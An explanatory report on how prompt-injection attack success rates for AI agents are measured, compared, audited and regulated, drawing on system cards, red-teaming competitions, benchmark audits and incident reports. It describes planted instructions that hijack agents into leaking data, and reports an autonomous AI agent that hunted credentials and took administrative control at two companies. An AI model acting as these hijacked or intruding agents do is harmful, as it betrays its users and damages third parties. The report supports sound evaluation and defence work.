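Improved attackers can also change which kinds of work appear safe. In February 2026, VentureBeat contrasted Opus 4.6's attack success rate of 78.6% in computer use with its 0% in coding, where it had resisted 200 attempts without any safeguards. In September, Fable 5.1 had a rate of 0.07% in computer use and 56.87% in coding against the stronger attacker. Gray Swan had developed that attacker for coding, so the computer-use rate may rise too if someone builds an equally good attacker for computer use.

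The zero in the browser test comes from a fixed set of attacks that professional testers developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then ran on its newer models. Each newer model was still vulnerable to some of them when run without safeguards. But no attacker revised an attack after watching auto mode block it. The result is therefore good evidence that auto mode stops attacks that worked on an earlier model, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies auto mode itself.

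### Rates that change between cards

The same model can have different attack success rates in different cards. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card, reports a 0.41% rate for Fable 5 against adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the September card, the rate for Fable 5 against the original Shade attacker was 9.70%, more than twenty times as high.

Part of the reason is the fallback, since Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5 in the September test. But Opus 4.8's rate in the June card was 2.09%, so the fallback alone would have raised Fable 5's rate only to about 2%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the attacker or the settings. Comparing Fable 5's June rate with Fable 5.1's September rate would suggest that the newer model was far worse, although it did slightly better on the same test.

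Gray Swan's benchmark changed as well. After Opus 5's release in July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for it after 15 attempts. In September the figure was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and started including the fallback. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's old rate therefore understates the progress, because 1.0% is half of the old rate but about a fifth of the new one.

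Anthropic could add those attacks because it stopped reporting results for some older models. Leaving these models out makes the comparison fairer, because contestants had tailored attacks to them but not to the models still in the chart. But the remaining models' low rates may not last once contestants target them.

Comparisons between developers on this benchmark are also uneven, because Gray Swan tested Claude models without their injection safeguards and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This would tend to make Claude look worse, but Claude models still did better than all the others. However, both Gemini 4 models did better than Claude Fable 5.2 on PromptArmor's office tasks.

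A reported setting can be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that in earlier cards, its runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had let the models think. The stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 was 19.47% with thinking and more than double that, 40.30%, without it. Anthropic disclosed the error and corrected the results, but readers of the earlier cards could not have detected it.

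### What a rate must state

A reported attack success rate can be interpreted only if it comes with:

- the product or model, its version, and any other model that may answer in its place
- the kind of task, and the tools the agent had
- which safeguards were on, and whether the model could think before acting
- who or what made the attacks, and whether they could adapt them to this model and these safeguards
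- the number of scenarios, the attempts at each, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios
- what counted as a success
- the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed with the same safeguards on
- who ran the test, and when

Anthropic's "0%" browser result can be restated with most of these details. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an automatic check found no successful injection in its test of Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork with thinking and auto mode on. The test made ten attempts in each of 110 browser environments, using attacks developed against Opus 4.7. This version still lacks the share of legitimate tasks that Fable 5.1 completed with auto mode on.

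## How can outsiders compare two agents fairly?

If a rival reported that 1% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded, outsiders couldn't tell from that figure and Anthropic's 0% for Fable 5.1 which product was safer. The two tests would have used different models, harnesses, tools, permissions, tasks and attackers. Either product might also have changed since its test, as Anthropic's did when Fable 5.2 came out about two months later.

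Researchers first have to decide what they are comparing. To learn which model resists attacks better, they need to run both models in the same harness. If they want to know which product to buy, they should test each model in its own harness, because customers get the two together.

### How far the harness moves a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses. Each of the nine combinations tried twice to fix the same 100 bugs from real software projects. The minimal harness kept the agent's whole history in the prompt and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised older steps, offered fewer tools and retried some failures. The full harness also checked the agent's work at each step and could return to an earlier state.

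| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

The share of bugs fixed was 8.5 to 13 percentage points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. Switching models within one harness changed it by at most 5 points. Each model also came first in one of the harnesses, so a developer could choose the harness in which its own model comes first.

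Some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. Kimi's lead in the improved harness is half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The researchers also made a large harness effect more likely by choosing models with nearly equal coding scores and building harnesses that differed widely. They limit their claim to long tasks and similarly capable models. However, public leaderboards also show that changing the harness can affect scores more than changing the model. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a coding benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, while the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness.

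The experiment measured completed work and did not include attacks on the agents. But the harness may matter even more for security, since it contains many of the defences, such as Anthropic's probes.

### What a harness disclosure should contain

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a "Harness Card" covering seven layers. The table summarises the fields for each layer, and the last column gives an example of how that layer could affect an attack success rate.

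| Layer | What to disclose | Possible effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, limits on time and steps | An agent that runs out of steps may never reach the planted text |
| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error messages | An agent that can't post can't leak data in a post |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, memory | A summary may drop the planted text or preserve it |
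| Scheduling | Stopping rules, retries, delegation | A retry may give the attack another chance |
| Observability | Logs and traces | Outsiders can check whether an attack really succeeded |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, anomaly detection | A check may stop a hijacked action |
| Governance | Permissions, allowlists, secrets, human approval | Permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do |

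The card was designed for benchmarks of completed work, and it has no field for a detector that scans incoming pages or for a fallback model that answers some requests. A security comparison needs both fields. Without the second, a reader of Anthropic's September results would not know that Opus 4.8 had answered most of the requests in the coding tests.

The researchers recommend testing at least two models in each of two harnesses to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Outsiders can do this with open harnesses. With closed products, they can usually compare only the complete packages because they can't, for example, move the model that runs Gemini in Chrome into another company's browser.

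### Benchmark errors that produce believable numbers

Even with identical settings, a comparison can fail because of errors in the benchmark's code. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an earlier prompt injection benchmark and found four defects.

The most basic problem was that 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. The harness planted an attack only if a text field matched one of four exact phrases, and those 39 didn't match. The harness ran their scenarios anyway, on default content, and counted them as attack trials.

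The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. Suppose a user asks for a report by email, and a planted instruction tells the agent to email the report to a stranger. An agent that ignores the instruction and emails only the user still uses the email tool, so the benchmark would record a successful attack. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had put in each tool call, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

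A third defect made defences look more disruptive than they were. The test environment lacked some of the files and emails that the legitimate tasks required, and when an agent failed to find them, the benchmark recorded the task as blocked by the defence. Finally, the benchmark saved only overall percentages, so nobody could trace a figure back to what an agent had done.

These errors were hard to notice because every scenario ran normally and the results were plausible. People expect small models to be easy to hijack, so a high attack success rate for one raises little suspicion. The one visible clue was that an agent with no defence, and so nothing that could block tasks, had a high rate of wrongly blocked tasks.

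Attacks on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 62.8% of the time in the old benchmark, but none of 43 succeeded in Shaw's. Part of that drop may come from a change in the attacks, because the old benchmark mostly repeated one crude injection and the new one uses subtler ones that the model may not have followed. Shaw therefore concludes only that the reported vulnerability "does not survive a valid harness", and does not call the model safe.

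Shaw's own harness refuses to start if it finds any of these problems:

- the place where the attack should go doesn't exist
- the legitimate task would never lead the agent to read the attack
- the attacker's goal requires a tool or a database column that doesn't exist
- the environment lacks something the legitimate task needs

The harness counts an attack as successful only if a tool call contains the details the attacker wanted, such as a stranger's address. It saves every call, its result and any decision by a defence, so other researchers can rescore a run without access to the model.

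The new harness scores legitimate tasks by tool name, so an agent that calls all the required tools passes even if it writes nonsense in the user's file. The harness's utility figures may therefore be too high.

### Failed tasks that look like security

An agent that fails at ordinary tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, another small model, failed all ten of Shaw's trivial tool-use tasks because it wrote ordinary text where the harness required tool calls. No attack could make such an agent send an email, so its attack success rate would be close to zero. Shaw reports its security as "unmeasurable rather than secure".

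The problem is harder to spot in an agent that works some of the time. If it often gets stuck at a shop's login page, it will rarely reach a planted review on a product page, and each run where it gets stuck counts as a failed attack. Reporting how often the agent read the planted text helps reveal this. Llama 3.1 8B opened the content containing the attack in 41 of 43 scenarios, so failure to reach the attack can't explain its attack success rate of zero.

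Conversely, errors in the test environment can make a capable agent look useless. An earlier report concluded that Gemma 4 12B could not use tools, but the model passed all ten of Shaw's trivial tasks. Running a few simple, harmless tasks in the same harness catches both kinds of mistake before anyone compares attack rates.

### Comparisons by public bodies and competitions

Government institutes don't sell agents, so they have less reason than vendors to favour a particular result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones on hijacking. CAISI recalls in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the DeepSeek models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. CAISI and the UK's AISI also work together to compare models,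 but not always on hijacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well a model can attack other systems, which doesn't show how well it resists a planted comment.

Competitions bring far more attackers to the same set of models. Gray Swan has run the largest public ones, with government institutes and AI developers as partners:

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models | Prizes |
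|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 22 | $171,800 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, published March 2026 | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 | 13 | $40,000 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Black, October–November 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | $300,000 |

The totals for the 2025 challenge come from Gray Swan (2025), and the number of participants comes from Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*. AISI named the challenge, and its sponsors included Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers also set aside $10,000 for over-refusals, where an agent refuses something it should do. This gave participants a reason to look for agents that were safe only because they refused too much.

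*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes in the latest round. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because the test environments require more technical skill. If so, the success rate of attacks on a model could fall between rounds partly because it faced fewer skilled attackers.

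### What the 2026 competition compared

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each of the 464 participants saw the models under random names, so nobody could target a company's model on purpose. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed it.

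The competition compared models rather than products. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off filters they normally run around their models. It also turned off thinking for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to produce. Real attackers rarely have this information.

Participants also divided their effort unevenly, making about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5. The success rates count every attempt, including practice attempts not submitted for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of submitted attacks did. For Opus 4.5, the rate per attempt was 0.5%, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

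The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the rerun 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 51% against Amazon's Nova Premier and 53% against Qwen3 VL.

Testing two agents with the same list of attacks isn't necessarily fair, because the result depends on which agent the attacks were developed against. The 44 attacks in the list that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the listed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who develops attacks on one product and tries them on a rival is likely to make the rival look safer than it is.

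Developers had a stake in the results. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are co-authors of the paper. The random names and coded checks left little room for favouritism in the scoring. Outsiders can run their own attacks with the open test kit, but most of the winning attacks remain private. Each developer received the ones against its own models, and AISI and CAISI received the full set.

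### A protocol for two browser agents

A small team could compare two browser agents, A and B, as follows:

1. Record each product's version, date and settings. Give both agents the same logins and permissions, and decide beforehand how to answer approval prompts.
2. Build a shop, a webmail service and a forum for the test, and write 50 harmless tasks that use them. Prepare a clean copy and an attacked copy of each task, identical except for the planted text.
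3. Confirm that both agents can open the sites and complete a few trivial tasks, and that each task requires reading the page where the attack will go.
4. Give the same attackers 20 practice attempts per task against each agent. Let them adapt to A and B separately, then choose one final attack per task for each agent.
5. Run every clean task and every attacked task five times on each agent, alternating between A and B so that an update during the test is likely to affect both results.
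6. Use code to check what really happened. An attack succeeds if the attacker's mailbox receives the private message, and a shopping task succeeds if the right goods are in the basket.
7. Report completed tasks beside successful attacks, with intervals for both.

A fixed rule for answering approval prompts matters because a tester could otherwise make a weak agent look safe by refusing every suspicious request. Many users approve almost every prompt, so a tester might run the attacks twice, once approving every prompt and once following a more careful rule.

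Attackers need equal practice against both agents, because a fixed list of attacks written for one would favour the other. Twenty slightly reworded copies of one injection are a weaker test than twenty different injections. In the competition, one template with minor changes accounted for 63 of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues examined.

Testers need to repeat attacks because the same attack doesn't always work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. If testers run only the final attacks five more times and don't count the practice attempts, a lucky success during practice won't inflate the result.

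Teams with little money could do more of their test runs where they would learn the most. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

### Why the lower attack rate can be the worse result

The following numbers are invented. They show what the protocol might produce from 250 clean runs and 250 attacked runs of each agent. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

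| Invented result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks completed | 30% (25–36%) | 84% (79–88%) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 28% (23–34%) | 80% (75–85%) |
| Attacked runs in which the agent read the planted text | 40% | 96% |
| Successful attacks, out of all attacked runs | 4% (2–7%) | 6% (4–10%) |
| Successful attacks, out of runs in which the agent read the text | 10% (6–17%) | 6% (4–10%) |

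A leaderboard that ranked agents by attack success alone would put A first because of a difference that could easily be due to chance, since the intervals for 4% and 6% overlap heavily. It would also leave out the difference in completed tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

A's attack success rate is also lower because A often failed before it reached the planted text. It read the text in only 100 of the 250 attacked runs, and 10 of those attacks (10%) succeeded. B read the text in 240 runs, and 15 attacks (about 6%) succeeded. These results don't show that A resists attacks better once it reads the text. It may even resist them less well, though these intervals overlap too and A may have reached the text mainly in the easier tasks.

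If every task is under attack and the user keeps trying until 100 tasks are done, A would take about 357 attempts and allow about 14 successful attacks, while B would take 125 attempts and allow seven or eight. B is the better choice for anyone who needs the work done. Someone who could not accept even B's rate of successful attacks should reject both agents, since A offers little safety beyond what comes from leaving most of the work undone.

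These intervals understate the uncertainty because the five runs of each task aren't independent. Adding new tasks would reduce it more than repeating the old ones. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the best defence, a difference that Shaw rightly declined to call an improvement.

### What outsiders can't control in closed products

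The protocol works best for software that researchers can install and freeze. For a closed browser agent, they can record the browser's version, but the company may change the model, a detector or the detector's threshold on its servers at any time. Repeating the same few clean and attacked tasks at the start, middle and end of the test may reveal a large change, though not its cause.

Hidden defences also make results hard to interpret. If an attack fails, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model ignored it, a detector removed it or another model answered. Outsiders can still compare products fairly, but they can't conclude which defence worked. A company might also restrict an account after repeated attacks, so later attempts would fail even if they might have worked from a new account. Testers should record blocked accounts and interrupted runs separately from failed attacks.

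Public institutes can sometimes get developers to switch safeguards off, but this leads to disputes over whether the test reflects the models as deployed and used. In *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, Zhang (August 2026) reported on a cybersecurity test in which AISI had disabled some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Anthropic replied that the set-up didn't represent any model it had deployed, and OpenAI said it didn't reflect normal use.

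Usage limits make large tests slow. The protocol requires 1,500 runs per agent, including practice, and an ordinary subscription may not allow that many in a week. Spreading them over months gives the products more time to change. Other companies' services have limits too. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge to steal a secret from an email agent. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, but the number of messages led Google to suspend an account used in the test.

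A private test site avoids that problem and keeps planted instructions away from strangers' agents. But products may treat an unknown site differently from a well-known one. For example, OpenAI checks links against an index of public pages. A new test site wouldn't be in that index, so the agent might stop at a warning that an attack posted on a well-known forum wouldn't trigger.

Terms of use may forbid attempts to bypass a product's safeguards, even on the tester's own account. If researchers ask for permission, the company may restrict what they test or publish. If they test without it, they risk losing access before they finish testing. A fair comparison may be impossible when one company allows testing and its competitor doesn't.

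## Who checks the claims that outsiders cannot test?

The published code of SPACE, Perplexity's sandbox, doesn't show which version or settings Perplexity's servers use, and any published design or detector has the same problem. To be confident that a product matches its published description, outsiders need either proof that would be hard for the company to fake or an independent inspector with access.

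### Matching the running product to the published code

Computers run compiled files rather than source code, so a company first has to show that a file came from the source it published. It can do this with reproducible builds, which let anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools get an identical file. People can compare two files by their hashes, short fingerprints that almost certainly differ if the files differ at all.

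A digital signature shows which company released a version and that nobody has altered it since. But a company can sign a file built from code it never published, so a signature can't replace a reproducible build. Some software makers list every signed version in a public log that they can add to but not edit, which makes it harder to secretly give one customer a special version.

These checks work best for software on the user's own computer. A developer can compile Codex's open-source harness and run that copy, although the model still runs on OpenAI's servers. Users never receive the files that run on a server, but remote attestation can help. As the software loads, a security chip in the server records its hash and signs the record. The user then compares this hash with that of the published version, but still has to trust the chip and its maker.

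Suppose Perplexity wanted to prove that a customer's session ran on SPACE 0.8.0 and could reach only two websites. A reproducible build and attestation could establish the version. The list of permitted sites is a setting, so Perplexity would also have to include it in the measurement or record it in a log. If each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. However, the log can't show anything that the software failed to record.

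A closed model is harder to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests that auditors use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. Even the same model can behave differently if the company changes the system around it, which the paper calls configuration drift. Its examples include a new tool, a relaxed filter threshold and a change in which model answers some users. Adding a fallback like Anthropic's, from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, would be the last kind of change.

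### Audits with inside access

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors use non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and the last column gives their forecast from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could miss | Readiness |
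|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a system, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of test logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in systems they didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
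| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and major decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Even in an AAL-1 audit, auditors could answer questions that outside testers cannot. For example, they could switch a classifier off and on to learn whether the model or the classifier had stopped an attack. At AAL-2, auditors could rerun a sample of a developer's own tests, such as Anthropic's browser scenarios, and check whether the company had published only its best results. They would also confirm that the tested version was the deployed one.

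The proposed audits cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer's best-known agent may be well protected while an internal tool with broader permissions is not. A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, Peters-Gill and colleagues hijacked a system of agents that CaMeL protected individually.

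A company-wide audit might still cover planted instructions only briefly. Brundage and colleagues list four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A hijacked agent that leaks a user's email could fall under more than one of these. They want every report to state its scope and exclusions, which a buyer would need to read before relying on a favourable conclusion.

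Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to specify the model version and settings it depends on, and to lapse when these change materially. Findings from an audit of Fable 5.1, for example, might have lapsed when Fable 5.2 came out.

### Keeping auditors independent

An auditor whose client can replace them has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that audit firms avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Other industries often start to worry about dependence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but there are so few leading AI developers that this limit may be impractical. At AAL-3,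 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

Auditors should also choose their own methods. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the record would include its objections and the auditors' replies. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

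Developers want to keep their models secret, and auditors want to keep their test items secret. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried running evaluations inside a secure area of a processor that protects both, but so far only with small systems that are not in production.

Much of this is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually negotiate private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so some of them could benefit from demand for auditing. But their criticism of current practice fits the best-documented audit of a browser agent, since the four injection techniques that Trail of Bits used against Comet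 stayed private until well after the browser's launch.

Customers could give vendors a reason to accept audits by refusing to buy products they can't check. The Hacker News reported that the research firm Gartner had advised companies to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future because of risks such as indirect prompt injection.

### Assurance for a particular agent

A bank that deploys an agent needs evidence about its own set-up, including the permissions and data it uses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard document for presenting that evidence. Staff of MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, helped write the draft.

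Each profile claims that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary, and tests can disprove that claim. The boundary specifies how autonomously the agent acts, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to read code and propose changes to internal software, but not to merge those changes or access secrets. A person would have to approve every merge, and the claim would expire after a month or after any material change to the model, tools or controls.

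The evidence for a profile can reach one of three levels:

- **Asserted.** The bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests.
- **Validated.** The bank tests the agent in the environment where it operates.
- **Verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs the report.

Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the lowest one becomes the headline:

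headline level = min(autonomy, setting, actions, controls)

If an independent assessor verifies the controls but the bank has only asserted the agent's autonomy, the whole profile counts as asserted. This prevents a bank from using one impressive test to distract from untested claims.

Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, as a precedent. Its assurance levels reflect how rigorously evaluators checked a product's security claims, so a product with modest claims can earn a high level. Similarly, a verified profile could show that an agent stays within its boundary, but readers would still have to judge whether the boundary is safe enough.

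The profile's tests check whether documents match how the agent is actually set up. If a policy gives an agent read-only access but its credential also allows writing, the profile records the conflict. A claim about controls fails if a control is documented but missing from the running system. The tests also examine approval logs. If people approve actions by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. To check for this, testers can slip harmless but incorrect proposals into a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's study of permission prompts used a similar method.

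The profile would provide only part of the evidence a security team needs. Its tests include instructions hidden in outside material, but Hsu and colleagues leave it to other frameworks to judge whether an agent's cybersecurity is adequate overall. The first phase of their five-phase plan is to agree on vocabulary, and they count it a success if two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. The rules for qualifying independent assessors come in the fourth phase. Until then, "verified" is a proposed label that buyers should not expect to find on products.

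### Bug bounties as evidence

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it to the company. Google offers up to $20,000 for breaches of the security boundaries around its Chrome agent. According to The Hacker News, qualifying reports include planted instructions that let an attacker do one of the following:

- make the agent take a rogue action without confirmation
- steal sensitive data without giving the user an effective opportunity to approve or refuse
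- get past a protection that should have stopped the attack

These rules turn parts of Google's design description into promises that outsiders can test. Parker wrote, for example, that the agent will try to pause before a purchase. A researcher who gets the agent to buy something without pausing has a reason to report the failure. An attack that gets the agent to choose overpriced flour may not qualify under the rules if the user sees the basket and confirms the payment.

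A low number of reports could mean that the agent is secure or that few skilled people looked for flaws. Some attacks work only occasionally, so a researcher may be unable to repeat one for the company. Others may fall outside the programme's rules. A criminal might also pay more than $20,000 for an attack on an agent that is logged in to people's email.

The overlap between independent searches is more informative than the number of reports. If one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, a simple estimate of the total is:

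total flaws ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and four of these are the same. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. A company could help outsiders make such estimates by publishing how many valid reports it received and how many were duplicates.

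### Incident reports as evidence

Incident reports show how defences coped with a real attacker. In December 2026, Perplexity described an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the agent spent two weeks looking for cloud credentials that would give access to other companies' AI models. The agent targeted Perplexity's own infrastructure, so the report does not show whether a planted comment could hijack Comet.

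Perplexity credits its defence against the attack to authorisation checks and validation of outgoing web addresses. The address check matters because Perplexity's servers open links for users, and an attacker may submit a link that leads to an internal address where a server could obtain credentials. Some links in this attack used a domain that resolved to a harmless address when first checked and to an internal one when the server connected. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) quotes Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, as saying that the company's software checks the address at connection time, so every attempt failed. This control is deterministic, and the explanation is specific enough for other companies to check whether they have the same protection.

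The report also reveals weaker controls. Per-account request limits did not stop the attacker, who switched to a new account whenever one reached its limit and used more than 40 in total. Perplexity says that Computer, its own agent, first flagged the attack on 2 November, the day the attacker sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. The first accounts dated from 24 to 28 October, so the quieter probing apparently went unnoticed for several days.

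Perplexity's claim that every attempt failed depends mainly on its own investigation, but its account includes details that an outside investigator could check. Amazon's audit logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups for files in Perplexity's storage, and Markovic reports that the attacker opened no private file. Perplexity also found more than 10,000 files on a server that the attacker had left exposed. These files are useful evidence because the attacker had no reason to flatter Perplexity, although Perplexity chose which of them to describe.

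Those files showed that the agent had got much further at two other companies. At one, it found a customer's access token in the deleted history of a code repository and used it to take administrative control of that customer's workspace. Perplexity notified both companies but did not name them. As a result, the public knows most about the company the attacker failed to breach. Published incidents are probably skewed this way, because a company gains more from describing an attack it stopped than one it missed.

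An outside investigation can reduce this bias. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried one out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

US state laws on frontier AI require some disclosure, but they focus on catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The forum attack on Comet, which could take over a user's account, falls far below that threshold. A developer can therefore comply without publishing how often attacks on its browser agent succeed. SB 53 does not cover companies that only build agents on other developers'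 models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If those audits mainly check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, they will cover hijacked agents only where the frameworks do.

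The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering agent security because it regulates some deployed systems as well as models. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must keep logs, allow human oversight and resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The last requirement could plausibly cover planted instructions. But an agent that buys groceries is unlikely to count as high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems can often assess their own compliance. Hsu and colleagues add that the Act has no measure of a deployed agent's operational reliability and requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy.

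The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models require adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents. These reports go to regulators, so customers may never see them.

Industry-specific rules also leave gaps. In April 2026, US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. Singapore's financial regulator has been more specific. In July it published a reference design, written with industry partners, in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

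### NIST's work on agent security

NIST has begun work that could lead to common tests for agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative gives priority to security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability between different companies' agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre has opened a project on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. NIST has also published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, which discusses how hard it is to detect changes in behaviour and collect logs spread across several systems.

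CAISI has asked companies for information on agent security. In Perplexity's reply, Li and colleagues called for benchmarks whose attacks adapt to the defence, rules for how one agent may delegate authority to another, and guidance on building secure systems from several agents.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not fill these gaps, because it sets no metric, threshold or benchmark for agents. Hsu and colleagues wrote in September that no published standard specifies how to describe a deployed agent's permissions, autonomy and containment in a form that others can test.
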